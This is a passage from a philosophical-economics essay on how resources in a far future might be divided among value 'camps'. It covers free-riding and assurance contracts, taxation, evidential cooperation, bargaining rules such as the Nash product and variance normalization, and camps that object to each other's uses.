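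Economists have found that dispersing wealth can reduce voluntary giving. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) shows that a small redistribution among people who already contribute leaves the total unchanged, while larger ones can change it by changing who contributes. For example, two people have 20 units between them, and each has utility ln *x* + ln *g*, where *x* is what that person keeps and *g* is the total given. If they have 10 each, both give 3⅓, for a total of 6⅔. If they have 12 and 8, they give 5⅓ and 1⅓, again 6⅔ in total. If they have 16 and 4, the poorer one gives nothing and the richer one gives 8. One person with all 20 would give 10.

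The effect is stronger in large groups. A 2019 review by Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, cites a 1988 result by the economist James Andreoni that only the richest contribute when there are many potential contributors. It also describes a case in which taking a dollar from each person who gives nothing and handing it to someone who gives can make everyone better off. All these results assume that each person treats the others' gifts as fixed, and an agreement would change that.

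### Why people would not simply sign a contract

Everyone in the main model wants the agreement, but each person would prefer to be the only one who stays out. Someone who stayed out while the others gave $9,900 each would enjoy almost the same amount of consensium, worth 495 points, and could still spend $9,600 on copies. Their utility would be about 755, compared with 505 for those who paid. Economists call this free-riding. Nobody can exclude the free-rider, because people benefit simply from the good existing.

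An assurance contract is meant to solve the problem by binding people only if enough of them sign. If it requires everyone's signature, signing is safe, since a signer contributes only if everyone else does and a refusal would end the deal. But one person who is irrational, or whose values the designer misjudged, can then block it.

Forethought therefore models a contract that needs only 90% of people to sign. Each of *N* people values the shared good at a fraction *m* of their private good and decides without knowing what the others will do. If enough people sign, each signer pays $1. If too few do, nobody pays. A signature makes a difference only if the contract would otherwise fall exactly one short. If it would have succeeded anyway, the signer has wasted a dollar. Forethought looks for an equilibrium in which everyone signs with the same probability and is indifferent between signing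 and not signing:

Pr(exactly 0.9*N* − 1 others sign) × (0.9*mN* − 1) = Pr(at least 0.9*N* others sign)

The left side is the expected gain from being the signer who makes the difference, and the right side is the expected waste.

With 1,000 people and *m* at 1%, success is worth $9 to each person, yet the contract succeeds only about a third of the time. With 100 million people and *m* at 0.1%, it succeeds 99% of the time. If *m* is 0.001%, success is worth $900 to each person at a cost of $1, but by the equation, the contract has only about one chance in a thousand of succeeding. (Forethought prints this chance as 0.001%, which appears to be a slip.) The contract usually fails at realistic population sizes unless the gains are enormous.

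The same game has better equilibria, in which exactly 90% of people sign. No signer wants to withdraw, because every signature is necessary, and the other 10% prefer to free-ride. Nishimura and Shinohara (2006) report that efficient voluntary outcomes exist when a public good is all-or-nothing, as it is under this contract. Forethought's pessimism therefore depends partly on its assumption that people cannot settle who will sign. A designer could publish a list of signers, but if the contract needed everyone on the list, one refusal would void it, as with a unanimous contract.

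The prospects are worse when a group can buy any amount of the good, as with consensium. Saijo and Yamato (2009), in *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation in the provision of non-excludable public goods*, prove that no mechanism in broad classes of one-shot mechanisms always gives everyone a reason to take part. In one example, two people have 10 and 20 units. A scheme that charges them according to how much they value the public good collects 5 from the first and 6 from the second, which provides 11 units. If the first person stays out, the second still gives 6, so the public good shrinks by almost half. The first person still prefers this, because they keep 10 private units instead of 5. The second would also rather stay out. For the schemes of this kind that they study, the cases in which everyone wants to join become rarer as the group grows and eventually disappear.

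Forethought considers two common remedies for free-riding. A dominant assurance contract pays signers a small sum if the contract fails, but free-riders hope it succeeds without them. Quadratic funding matches donations, but someone outside the scheme has to provide the matching money. Forethought has spent less time on schemes with several rounds, in which people can see who has already paid, so these may offer a solution.

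Superintelligent AI might make unanimous contracts less fragile by predicting which deals everyone would accept, so that the designer offered only those. But people who expected such an offer could free-ride by changing their own values so that they no longer cared about consensium. The designer would leave them out, and the others would contribute the resources for a good that the free-riders had originally wanted. Everyone has the same incentive, so the deal could collapse before anyone offered it. The designer might commit in advance to including everyone who had ever cared about the good, so that anyone who changed their values would prevent the deal. Forethought expects a race between designers and potential free-riders to commit first.

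### Taxation

Forethought falls back on governments, which can force people to pay. It prefers governments to social norms, which probably work best in communities of hundreds or thousands of people and can enforce arbitrary goals with harsh penalties. It recommends spreading power widely while keeping one government, or a fairly small number, able to tax people for shared goods they vote for. It warns against leaving millions of independent polities with no way to make each other contribute.

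In the linear model, the number of governments matters less than whether each has enough citizens. If the million galaxy owners lived in a hundred states of 10,000 people, each state could make its citizens ten times better off by taxing them to fund consensium, even if no other state did the same. All hundred would do so, and the universe would contain as much consensium as under a single government. With a ratio of five billion, only a state with more than five billion citizens would have a reason to fund it.

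Taxes also fall on people who do not value what the taxes fund. Christiano would be happy to let purely selfish people opt out of redistribution, but points out that a government cannot simply ask people whether they want to pay more tax. He accepts that the most selfish will lose a little. They would lose more in a divided universe, because the tax in the main model takes 99% of everything.

### Cooperating with distant agents

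Evidential cooperation in large worlds is a proposal for funding shared goods without contracts or taxes. It starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Exact copies of each other will choose alike, so a player who cooperates learns that the other is cooperating too. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating because it judges an act by what it is evidence for, while causal decision theory judges an act by what it causes and is usually read as recommending defection. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) extends the idea to a universe or multiverse so large that it contains many similar reasoners too far away ever to affect one another.

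Suppose a galaxy owner accepts this reasoning. If the owner makes copies of themselves, that is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are copying themselves too, which the owner does not value. If the owner makes consensium, that is evidence that the others are making it too, and the owner values all of it. Forethought measures the advantage of making consensium as the number of correlated agents who share the owner's consensus values, divided by the number who share the owner's private values. It suggests that one dollar could be matched by more than 10³⁰ dollars. The owner would no longer gain by free-riding, since that would be evidence that the others were free-riding too. A ruler who owned everything on Earth would also have a reason to fund consensium, so the case for dispersing power would lose much of its importance.

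The conclusion assumes, among other things, that there are enough distant agents and that a rational agent should treat its choices as evidence about theirs. The FAQ *Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections* replies to the worry that any one agent's influence on another would be tiny. If each of a vast number of distant choices has a small and fairly independent chance of matching, many will almost certainly match. The reply fails if the chances are strongly correlated, and causal decision theorists would reject the reasoning in any case.

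The most doubtful assumption is that an owner's choice is correlated with the choices of agents who have different values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million agents are correlated with an owner and 100 of them share the owner's private values. The multiplier is 10,000, so an owner who values consensium a thousandth as much as copies gains tenfold by funding it. Now suppose that the owner's choice settles what those 100 will do, but raises the chance that each of the others will do the same by only one in 10,000. The others then count as about 100 agents together, the multiplier falls to about 2, and the owner should make copies. A larger universe would not raise the multiplier, since it would contain more of both groups, except for an owner whose private values concern only themselves, because nobody else would share those values. Writers at Forethought disagree about how closely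 agents' values are correlated with their ways of deciding.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values. Buhler (2023) made a similar case in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, though he later had reservations about parts of it. He argues that two agents' decisions match only if they have compatible decision theories, similar ways of forming beliefs and compatible evidence. Even one person on two different days might fail this test because of their mood or who brought them the idea. The agents who pass are likely either to share one's values or to have values one cannot predict. Unpredictable values are a particular problem for consensium, because an owner who cannot tell what distant agents value cannot know what to produce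 for them.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, formally models some of this. The gains from cooperation depend on how likely each agent thinks it is that others have different values. An agent certain that everyone else shares its type has nobody to trade with. As that likelihood falls, the gains fall roughly with its square if returns to resources follow a square root, and more slowly if returns are logarithmic. Treutlein also shows that cooperators can reach a Pareto optimal outcome only if they all maximize the same weighted sum of their utilities. They would have to settle on those weights without communicating, and a subgroup could sometimes do better by leaving and cooperating only among its members.

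### Which goods get the money

When the ten billion people in Forethought's model coordinate, 99% of all resources go to a single good. This is close to the future that dividing resources was supposed to avoid, though each owner prefers it to the uncoordinated outcome. Pluralists might not mind if the private goods that owners gave up were only copies of themselves, which nobody else valued. They would mind more if those goods were religious communities, art or ways of life whose value did not depend on how many people cared about them.

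Groups will not always pool their resources for the most widely shared good. Forethought imagines ten billion people, a billion of whom are nationalists for the same nation. Each nationalist values a unit spent on copies of themselves at 1, a unit that benefits the nation at 0.01 and a unit of consensium at 0.0001. If the nationalists pool their resources for the nation, each dollar is worth 10⁹ × 0.01, or 10 million. If all ten billion people pool for consensium, each dollar is worth 10¹⁰ × 0.0001, or 1 million. The nationalists therefore fund the nation. If there were ten such nations, each would fund its own good. The future would be more varied, but ten times worse by the nationalists' own standards than if all ten billion people had cared about one nation.

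The nationalist's sum is a form of weighing. For people of equal wealth, a good's weight is the number of people in the group multiplied by how much each values it relative to their private good. Group sizes and strengths of preference determine the weights, so nobody has to decide that one good matters more than another. A good can fail because few people value it, even if those people are right about it.

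Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Consensium is the only shared good that 900,000 of them value, and wilderness is the only one that the other 100,000 value. Each person values their group's shared good a thousandth as much as their own copies. If each group pools separately, consensium's supporters become 900 times better off and wilderness's supporters 100 times. If a majority taxes everyone to fund consensium, its supporters gain another 11%, while the wilderness group ends up with nothing it values. A group of 500 with a third shared good would not gain from pooling, since each member would value what the whole group funded only half as much as the copies they could have funded alone. Forethought says it would be better if any set of people could fund what they collectively value without forcing others to pay. Taxpayers could perhaps choose which shared good their taxes supported,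 but the government would have to stop them from naming one that only they cared about.

The quality of the shared good matters more than how altruistic people are. Among a million coordinated owners, someone who values consensium a tenth as much as copies and someone who values it a thousandth as much would both support spending everything on it. But a consensus could form around something worthless, such as leaving vast regions of space as nature preserves, or something harmful, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively. Forethought would prefer private consumption to either, but expects such cases to be outweighed because most people's values are not directly opposed. Even a sensible consensus could fall well short of the best use of resources. For example, humans might fund societies of happy humans even if other kinds of mind could have more joy or freedom for the same resources.

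People may also agree on less than they seem to. Those with very different worldviews now agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, but Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that these are useful for many different goals. A hedonist and someone who wants to build shrines can both support a hospital, but they may want different things done with a galaxy.

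## Rules for setting the shares

Trade and pooling both start from holdings that somebody has already assigned. A rule for assigning them sets each value system's fraction of all resources using facts such as how likely the system is to be right, how many people hold it, or how fast its returns diminish. Different rules rely on different facts, so in the same case one rule may give a value system half of all resources while another gives it about 1%.

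### Shares in proportion to credence

One rule for a single agent who is unsure which values are right is to set each theory's share equal to the agent's credence in it, or degree of belief that it is true. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd gives the example of a banker who plans to donate most of her earnings. She has 60% credence in a theory on which global health charities are by far the best cause, and 40% credence in one that favours helping future generations. Lloyd thinks she should give 60% of the money to global health charities and 40% to helping future generations. In symbols, *s*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the agent's credence in theory *i* and *s*ᵢ is the share of resources that the agent uses as that theory recommends.

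The leading alternative is to maximize expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons for an act according to a theory. The banker would score each option on both theories, multiply the scores by her credences and add them up. Suppose that on each theory a dollar for the favoured cause does as much good as five dollars for the other. If she gives *h*% to global health, the expected score is 0.6(100 + 4*h*) + 0.4(500 − 4*h*) = 260 + 0.8*h*. The proportional gift scores 308, and giving everything to health scores 340. Health would get the whole budget even if her credence in the theory favouring it were only 51%. By the same reasoning, someone who leaned slightly toward hedonism over an equally linear rival might fill the universe with hedonium.

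Lloyd arrives at proportional division by imagining an economy. Each theory has a representative who is certain that the theory is true and owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in it. Representatives can spend their shares as they like, trade with one another and sign contracts. The agent should do whatever the representatives would do between them. The banker's two representatives have nothing to offer each other, so each spends their own share.

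Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend a similar theory and point out that some large philanthropists already divide their giving in roughly this way. They also show when the agent should depart from the proportions. In their example, Jane divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism, which favours funding fertility treatment, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is gravely wrong and favours funding contraception. If each theory's representative spends half the money on their favourite cause, the effects cancel out. Both would rather buy malaria nets, so they agree to spend all the money on nets. Proportional shares are therefore a default, which the representatives will give up for anything they both prefer.

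Contracts can also cover choices at different times. In one of Lloyd's cases, an agent with equal credence in two theories spends 100 units now and 100 later. The good ranked highest by the first theory is available only now, and the good ranked highest by the second is available only later. Each theory's representative reaches a value of 750 if they split each batch in half, but 1,100 if the first controls all of the first batch and the second controls all of the second.

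Some choices cannot be split, such as whether to leave the Earth untouched. Lloyd would hold a lottery in which each representative's chance of deciding equals the agent's credence in the theory represented. When there are many indivisible things, a separate lottery for each divides them nearly in proportion to credence. If the banker held a lottery between the two theories for each of 20 billion galaxies, the first theory's share would typically be within 0.0004 percentage points of 60%. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether anyone should actually act on such a lottery. They also describe a version in which the agent takes whichever option is most likely to win, but then a theory with 51% credence would determine every contested choice that cannot be split.

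### How much is at stake on each theory

Proportional division seems to ignore how much is at stake. Lloyd raises this objection with a theory and an amplified version of it, on which every difference between options matters a hundred times as much. Moving credence from the theory to its amplified version does not change the shares, though it would often change which option maximizes expected choiceworthiness.

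Lloyd replies that there is no common scale on which one theory's stakes could be a hundred times another's. Suppose the world's population could grow from 6 billion to 24 billion if average happiness fell by half. Total utilitarians would welcome this and average utilitarians would not. If one unit of total happiness on the first theory matters as much as one unit of average happiness on the second, the stakes for total utilitarianism are 12 billion times as large. Multiplying the average utilitarian's stakes by 12 billion makes them equal in this case. But if the population could grow from 6 billion to 7 billion while average happiness fell by 0.1%, the total utilitarian's stakes would still be about 80 times as large.

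This example is less decisive than Lloyd suggests, because someone who believed in a common scale would also expect some choices to matter more on one theory and some to matter more on the other. The harder problem for a common scale is that nothing in either theory sets the exchange rate between them, so whoever picks the rate decides which theory usually prevails.

Ignoring amplification also prevents an unlikely theory with enormous stakes from taking the whole budget. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor who could save a child from malaria or support a charity that claims to save souls from eternal damnation. The donor has almost no faith in the religion, but if it is true, a soul is astronomically more valuable than a life. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness may therefore require giving all the money to the religious charity, a result that philosophers call fanaticism. Under proportional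 division, a theory with a credence of one in a thousand controls a thousandth of the budget, however large its claims. This protection is hard to keep if a theory's share rises with its stakes, because a large enough amplification would then outweigh any credence, however low.

Proportional division also doesn't account for how much each theory gains from a larger share. Suppose an agent gives hedonism 70% credence and a satiable common-sense view 30%. On the logarithmic curve with *k* = 10⁴⁰, the common-sense view reaches 98.7% of its ideal with 30% of the universe and would still reach 95% with 1%. The representatives could fix this by trading if the hedonist had something to offer for distant galaxies, such as a share of the money the agent spends this century. If the agent controls only the galaxies, the common-sense representative has no reason to give up its surplus.

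### Five rules for camps

Rules for dividing resources among camps have to serve actual people. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) note in *Moral Uncertainty* that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, so fairness matters more here than in dividing resources among theories. Credences also cannot set the shares, since each camp may be certain of its own values.

In the formulas below, *n* is the number of camps, *s*ᵢ is camp *i*'s share, and *v*ᵢ is the value it gets, on a scale from 0 if it has nothing to 1 if it has everything. The disagreement point, *d*ᵢ, is the value it gets if talks fail.

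- **Equal shares.** Every camp gets the same fraction of resources, *s*ᵢ = 1/*n*.
- **Weighted sum.** Give each camp a weight *w*ᵢ and choose the division that makes the sum of *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ as large as possible.
- **Nash product.** Multiply together the camps' gains over the disagreement point, *v*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ, and choose the division with the largest product.
- **Equal fractions of the ideal.** Move every camp the same fraction of the way from its disagreement point to *u*ᵢ, the best it could get, so that (*v*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ)/(*u*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ) is the same for all camps and as large as possible.
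- **Variance normalization.** Measure how widely each camp's values spread over the possible options, using the standard deviation σᵢ, and choose the division that makes the sum of *v*ᵢ/σᵢ as large as possible.

The economist John Harsanyi gave the main argument for a weighted sum. Suppose that every camp, and the compromise between them, ranks gambles by their expected value, and that the compromise never ranks one gamble below another when every camp finds the first at least as good. Then the compromise must be a weighted sum of the camps' values. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, which matter a lot for linear camps. If two linear camps have different weights, the one with the larger weight gets everything, and if the weights are equal, every split is equally good.

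The mathematician John Nash proved in 1950 that only the product rule satisfies four conditions:

- Rescaling one camp's values changes nothing.
- No other agreement would help one camp without hurting another.
- Camps in identical positions get identical results.
- Removing an option that the rule did not choose leaves its choice unchanged.

Treutlein adds that a bargaining model in which the parties take turns making offers leads to the same result as the risk of a breakdown between rounds shrinks to zero. If both camps are linear and get nothing without a deal, maximizing the Nash product gives each half. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt 2019) applies a version that raises each theory's gain to the power of the agent's credence in it. For two linear theories whose disagreement point is the worst outcome for each, this version reproduces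 proportional division.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky rejected Nash's fourth condition and proposed giving each camp the same fraction of its best possible outcome. If that outcome improves, the camp may reasonably aspire to more, even if nobody would choose it. Their rule ensures that such an improvement never leaves the camp worse off.

Variance normalization tries to give each value system equal influence. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord propose it for theories that have no common scale. They measure a theory's influence by its distance from a theory that ranks every option equally, since such a theory has no influence on a decision. This distance is the standard deviation of the theory's values. They reject the simpler method of treating every theory's best option as equally good and every theory's worst option as equally bad. Suppose Sophie has 1% credence in a theory on which lying is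 absolutely wrong and 99% in a utilitarian theory whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion lives saved. The simpler method makes one lie as bad as the ten billion lives of agony, so Sophie must not lie to a murderer even to save her family. The same would be true if her credence in the absolutist theory were one in a hundred million.

### One case under all five rules

Suppose a linear camp and a satiable camp divide the universe, and each gets nothing if talks fail. If the satiable camp's share is *s*, it values the outcome at ln(1 + *ks*)/ln(1 + *k*), with *k* = 10⁴⁰, and the linear camp values it at 1 − *s*. The variance normalization in the table gives equal weight to every split from 0–100 to 100–0.

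| Rule | Satiable camp's share | Satiable camp's value | Linear camp's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 99.2% | 50% |
| Variance normalization | 28.9% | 98.7% | 71.1% |
| Equal fractions of the ideal | 3.6% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Nash product | 1.13% | 95.1% | 98.9% |
| Equally weighted sum | 1.09% | 95.1% | 98.9% |

The last row is the easiest to check. Since ln(1 + *k*) is about 92.1, slightly increasing the satiable camp's share, *s*, adds value at a rate of about 1/(92.1*s*), while the linear camp loses value at a rate of 1. The rates are equal when *s* is 1/92.1, or 1.09%. The Nash product gives almost the same answer because it depends on percentage changes in the camps' values, while the sum depends on changes in points, and these are nearly the same when both camps are close to 100%.

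Every rule gives the satiable camp at least 95% of its ideal, so the choice of rule matters mostly to the linear camp, which gets between 50% and 99% of its ideal. None of the rules supports a human share as small as the 0.01% that Shulman and Bostrom favour, since even the least generous gives the satiable camp about a hundred times that share.

### What happens if talks fail

The Nash product depends heavily on the disagreement point. The table repeats the calculation for several ways in which talks might end.

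| If talks fail | Satiable camp's share under the Nash product |
|---|---|
| Both camps get nothing | 1.1% |
| They toss a coin for everything | 1.2% |
| They fight, and the linear camp has a 90% chance of taking everything | 0.13% |
| They fight, and the satiable camp has a 90% chance of taking everything | 11% |
| Each keeps half | 50% |

No bargain takes place in the last row, because each camp already owns half and neither can gain without the other losing. The property rights theory works this way because ownership is its disagreement point. Lloyd's representatives get proportional shares because Lloyd gives them proportional shares to start with. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that theories do not literally bargain, so no fact settles what would happen if they failed to agree. They consider three possible disagreement points: a lottery weighted by credence, the worst available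 outcome for each theory, and doing nothing. They suggest choosing whichever gives satisfactory results. If someone picks the disagreement point that way, the bargain cannot be an independent argument for the result.

There might be a fact about which camp would win a fight, but setting shares by it rewards strength. In the table, the satiable camp's share rises from 0.13% to 11% as its chance of winning rises from 10% to 90%, although its values stay the same. This is the "might makes right" problem that Shulman and Bostrom raised about bargaining power.

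They also object to rules that give every set of preferences an equal say. Such rules have the digital thermostat problem, and they ignore emotional intensity, which people use to judge how strongly they and others want something. They also give powerful agents no more weight than powerless ones, so the powerful may refuse to take part. In the worked example, variance normalization leaves the linear camp with 71%, so the camp would do better to walk away if it had a 90% chance of winning a fight. Treutlein rejects variance normalization for the same reason, citing a two-player game where the rule leaves one player worse off than having no agreement.

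Everybody will accept a rule only if it respects the existing balance of power, so a rule that ignores that balance needs somebody to enforce it. Shulman and Bostrom do not claim to have solved this problem. A strong party that wanted to help the weak could choose not to use its advantage, but it would then be relying on some other idea of a fair share.

### Measuring each camp's value

The satiable camp gets a small share under the Nash product because it is easily satisfied. If *k* were 10²⁰, its returns would diminish more slowly and its share would be 2.3% instead of 1.1%. If it claimed to be linear and the other camp believed it, it would get 50%. The lie would raise its true value from 95.1% to 99.2%, while the linear camp would lose almost half of its ideal value. Camps therefore have an incentive to overstate how much they value additional resources, and others need a way to check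 their claims.

Lloyd objects that a theory can lose influence in this way merely because it is cautious about risk. If value is measured by choices between gambles, someone who finds 36% of a budget as good as a 60% chance of all of it has a square-root value curve. In the banker's case, suppose the global health theory has such a curve and the other theory is linear. If the disagreement point is a lottery weighted by credence, maximizing the Nash product gives global health about 50% of the money. If it is the worst outcome for each theory, global health gets about 43%. Lloyd sees no reason why attitudes to gambling should reduce its share below 60%. The objection is strong when a curve reflects only dislike of risk, but it doesn't apply to a camp that has little use for more resources. We cannot tell from choices between gambles which of the two a curve reflects.

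To avoid numerical scales, Lloyd sets contract terms with a rule that uses only rankings. The rule covers agreements that waste nothing and leave nobody worse off than at the disagreement point. For each party, it calculates the fraction of these agreements that are no better for that party than the proposed one, then picks the agreement whose lowest fraction is highest. In the worked example, this gives a 50–50 split, since each camp finds it at least as good as half of the possible splits. The result doesn't depend on how quickly each camp's value levels off.

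But the rule still requires a way to measure half of the possible splits. If it gave equal weight to each tenfold range of the satiable camp's share, from one part in 10⁴⁰ up to everything, the midpoint would be one part in 10²⁰. Lloyd has to assume that the right measure is ordinary units such as hours, rather than their logarithms.

Variance normalization has the same problem. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord noticed that the spread of a theory's values changes if one option is described as two, for instance by distinguishing flicking a switch to the left from flicking it to the right. They solve this by giving every option a size, so that the sizes of a divided option's parts add up to the size of the original, but someone still has to choose the sizes. In the worked example, counting all splits equally gives the satiable camp 28.9%, while counting each tenfold range equally gives it 0.27%.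 If the only options are that one camp or the other gets everything, both camps' values have the same spread and the satiable camp gets 1.09%, as with the equally weighted sum.

Even an option that nobody wants can change the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a grant-maker who is unsure whether animals matter morally and scores four applications under two versions of utilitarianism.

| Application | All sentient creatures count | Only humans count |
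|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose the grant-maker gives the two theories equal credence. Without the last application, variance normalization favours eradicating the disease. Adding that application makes the first theory's values spread much more widely, so normalization shrinks every other difference on that theory and the cash transfers come out ahead. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only over options that no other option beats on every theory. Without a restriction like this, camps could reduce a rival's influence by adding an atrocity that the rival hates to the list of options.

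### Counting the camps

Equal shares and the Nash product both give a camp a reason to split. If one of a hundred equal camps divides in two, its members' combined share rises from 1% to almost 2%. In the worked example, if the satiable camp negotiates as two parties that want the same thing, the Nash product gives them 2.2% together rather than 1.1%. If the linear camp splits this way instead, the satiable camp's share falls to about 0.6%.

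Under the rule of equal fractions, a camp's share stays the same when it divides into parties that want the same thing. Treutlein considers this a fault. In his example, three players divide a surplus and two of them have the same values. Equal fractions gives the pair half of it, while the Nash product gives them two thirds. If each player stands for a person, two people should perhaps count for more than one, but if each stands for an opinion, counting the same opinion twice seems unfair.

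Weights can keep a theory or camp from gaining by splitting. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that dividing a theory into identical versions changes nothing when credences serve as exponents in the Nash product, because *x*ᵃ*x*ᵇ = *x*ᵃ⁺ᵇ. Proportional division has the same property, since two versions of hedonism with 35% credence each together control the same 70% as a single version with 70% credence. This works because credences add up to 100% and the agent already has them. Camps need another source for their weights. If they use headcounts, the weights favour whoever can make the most copies of themselves. Treutlein notes that players who discount the future more have a weaker bargaining position in the model of alternating offers. That would favour camps that care about the distant future, whatever the merits of their values.

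The number of linear camps matters too. Suppose there are one satiable camp and ten linear ones. Under the Nash product, the satiable camp gets 0.12% of resources and reaches 93% of its ideal, while each linear camp gets almost 10% of resources. Equal fractions holds every camp to the fraction the linear camps can reach, so all eleven end up at about 10% of their ideals, and the satiable camp gets one part in 10³⁶ of the universe. Raising the satiable camp to 93% of its ideal would take only about one hundredth of a percentage point from each linear camp, but the rule forbids this because the fractions would no longer be equal. Treating the ten linear camps as one would avoid this result, but they might have nothing in common except the shape of their value curves.

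### When the bargain takes place

Bargaining over everything at once can give a different result from bargaining over one thing at a time. In the earlier example of planets and stars, if the two camps negotiated over each kind of territory separately, they would split each in half, and each camp would reach 50% of its ideal. If they bargained over both together, each would take the kind it preferred and reach 75%.

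Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds and illustrate it with Jenny, who faces two choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give a million dollars either to homeless people or to preventing extinction. She has equal credence in two theories. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours preventing extinction. Common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours the homeless. If she treats the choices separately, maximising the Nash product means tossing a coin for each. If she treats them as one, it means following each theory on the choice where its preference is stronger, so she lets the two die and funds extinction prevention.

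The best solution would be a single bargain over everything Jenny will ever do, but nobody could work one out. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think any smaller set of choices would be arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that an agent should bargain over whatever plans she can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide both questions together, so she should. This limit is reasonable for one person, but for camps it would make the result depend on how much the negotiators could plan at once. Camps with superintelligent advisers might be able to negotiate over nearly everything.

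The terms also depend on what the parties know when they bargain. In another of Lloyd's cases, an agent with equal credence in two theories has 100 units to spend now and a 20% chance of receiving 100 more. The first theory condemns the way the second would spend the later units. The first theory's representative therefore gives up all influence over today's spending in return for a promise that, if the extra units arrive, about 75 of them will go to a use that the first theory accepts. If both representatives had known that the units would arrive, they would have agreed on only about 55.

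When the units arrive, Lloyd thinks the agent should follow the second figure, because the first theory should not profit from the agent's earlier ignorance. He treats changes in credence the same way, recalculating all past contracts as if the agent had always had her present beliefs. So a theory she has largely abandoned loses most of what it had bargained for.

That approach works for one person, who bears both sides of every contract. Camps that recalculated this way could not insure one another, because a camp could accept payment for taking on a risk and then, if the risk came true, hand over only what it would have owed if everyone had foreseen it.

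## When one camp cares what another does with its share

Few people are indifferent to what other camps do with their shares, even in a distant galaxy, though the earlier arithmetic mostly assumed that each camp cares only about its own share. People content with the Milky Way might still object if their neighbours filled the next galaxy with factory farms.

Suppose camp A values an outcome at its own share minus *d* times camp B's share, where *d* is how bad B's use of a galaxy is by A's standards, compared with how good A's own use is. If A holds a share *s* and B holds the rest, the outcome is worth *s* − *d*(1 − *s*) to A. On this scale, an empty universe is worth zero and A having everything is worth 100%. With *d* = 1, an even split is worth no more to A than an empty universe. With *d* = 10, A would prefer an empty universe to one where B holds only 10%, because 0.9 − 10 × 0.1 = −0.1.

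| *d* | A's value if B holds 10% | A's value at an even split | B's share above which A prefers an empty universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 45% | 91% |
| 1 | 80% | 0% | 50% |
| 10 | −10% | −450% | 9% |
| 100 | −910% | −4,950% | 1% |

If B feels the same way about A, their two values add up to 1 − *d* however they divide the resources. When *d* is above 1, no division can leave both camps better off than they would be with an empty universe. With *d* = 3, an even split is worth −100% to each, and both would gain from agreeing to leave the universe empty.

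Even mild disapproval adds up when there are many camps. Suppose a hundred linear camps hold 1% each, and each finds the others' use of a galaxy a hundredth as bad as its own use is good. Each camp gets 1% from its own share and loses 0.99% to the other 99 camps, which leaves 0.01%.

Concern about what others do with their shares also undermines the bargain between satiable and linear camps. On the logarithmic curve with *k* = 10⁴⁰, a 0.01% share is worth 90% to a satiable camp. If the camp also objects to what happens in the other 99.99%, the value of this split falls to 80% with *d* = 0.1 and to −10% with *d* = 1. Such a camp gains at least *d* for every unit it keeps from the other camp, however much it already has, so it bargains as if its values were linear.

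### Suffering, rights and empty space

People who care most about preventing suffering are likely to have a high *d*. If they care about nothing else, owning a galaxy helps them only by keeping out someone who would cause suffering there. They would gain more from conditions on how everyone else uses their shares.

Someone who cares about rights may think that they themselves must never torture anyone, or that there should be as little torture as possible. The first person can accept a division in which others do terrible things, although they might refuse to sign a treaty that gives territory to torturers. The second has a high *d* and will want a say over every share.

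The beings a camp creates are the hardest case because they took no part in the negotiations. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* notes that people could design digital minds that never complain and enjoy their servitude, and that this might still be bad. A camp that objects cannot settle the matter by asking these minds whether they are content, because it may think their contentment is part of the wrong.

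Some people may want space left as it is. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* gives the example of environmentalists keeping the Earth while utilitarians spread to distant galaxies. This works if the environmentalists care only about the Earth. Someone who values untouched galaxies in proportion to their number could still get half of what they want if half the universe were left alone. But if any settlement ruins what a person values, every division is worthless to them, and they would value only a veto or a chance of one.

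### Paying a camp to change

A camp that objects to how another uses its share can sometimes pay it to change. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) defend markets and democratic government as the best institutions for the far future. They treat externalities, such as pollution that harms people outside a deal, as failures to bargain. According to the Coase theorem, if bargaining were costless, the polluter and the victims would agree on the best level of pollution no matter who held the legal right at the start. Goldstein and Salib expect AI to make bargaining much cheaper.

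Suppose two linear camps each hold half of all resources, and B's favourite use of its half has *d* = 3 for A, so A's value is −100%. B could switch to a use that harms nobody and is 95% as good by its own standards. If A gives B 2.7% of all resources to switch, B ends up slightly better off by its own standards, and A's value rises to 47.3%. Forethought expects similar bargains over digital minds. If most people care little about these minds but could treat them better at little sacrifice, a minority that does care could greatly improve the minds' welfare through such bargains.

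The Coase theorem does not settle who should pay. If B had no right to the harmful use, it would have to switch without payment, and A would keep its full half. If many camps object to what B does, each would like the others to pay, which is the free-rider problem again. Payment also raises the problem of counterfactual trust again.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that externalities will overwhelm markets as populations grow, because most are local, like the risk of a car crash. But moral objections need not be local, since a person who objects to suffering may object just as much when it happens a billion light years away.

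### Separate societies under common rules

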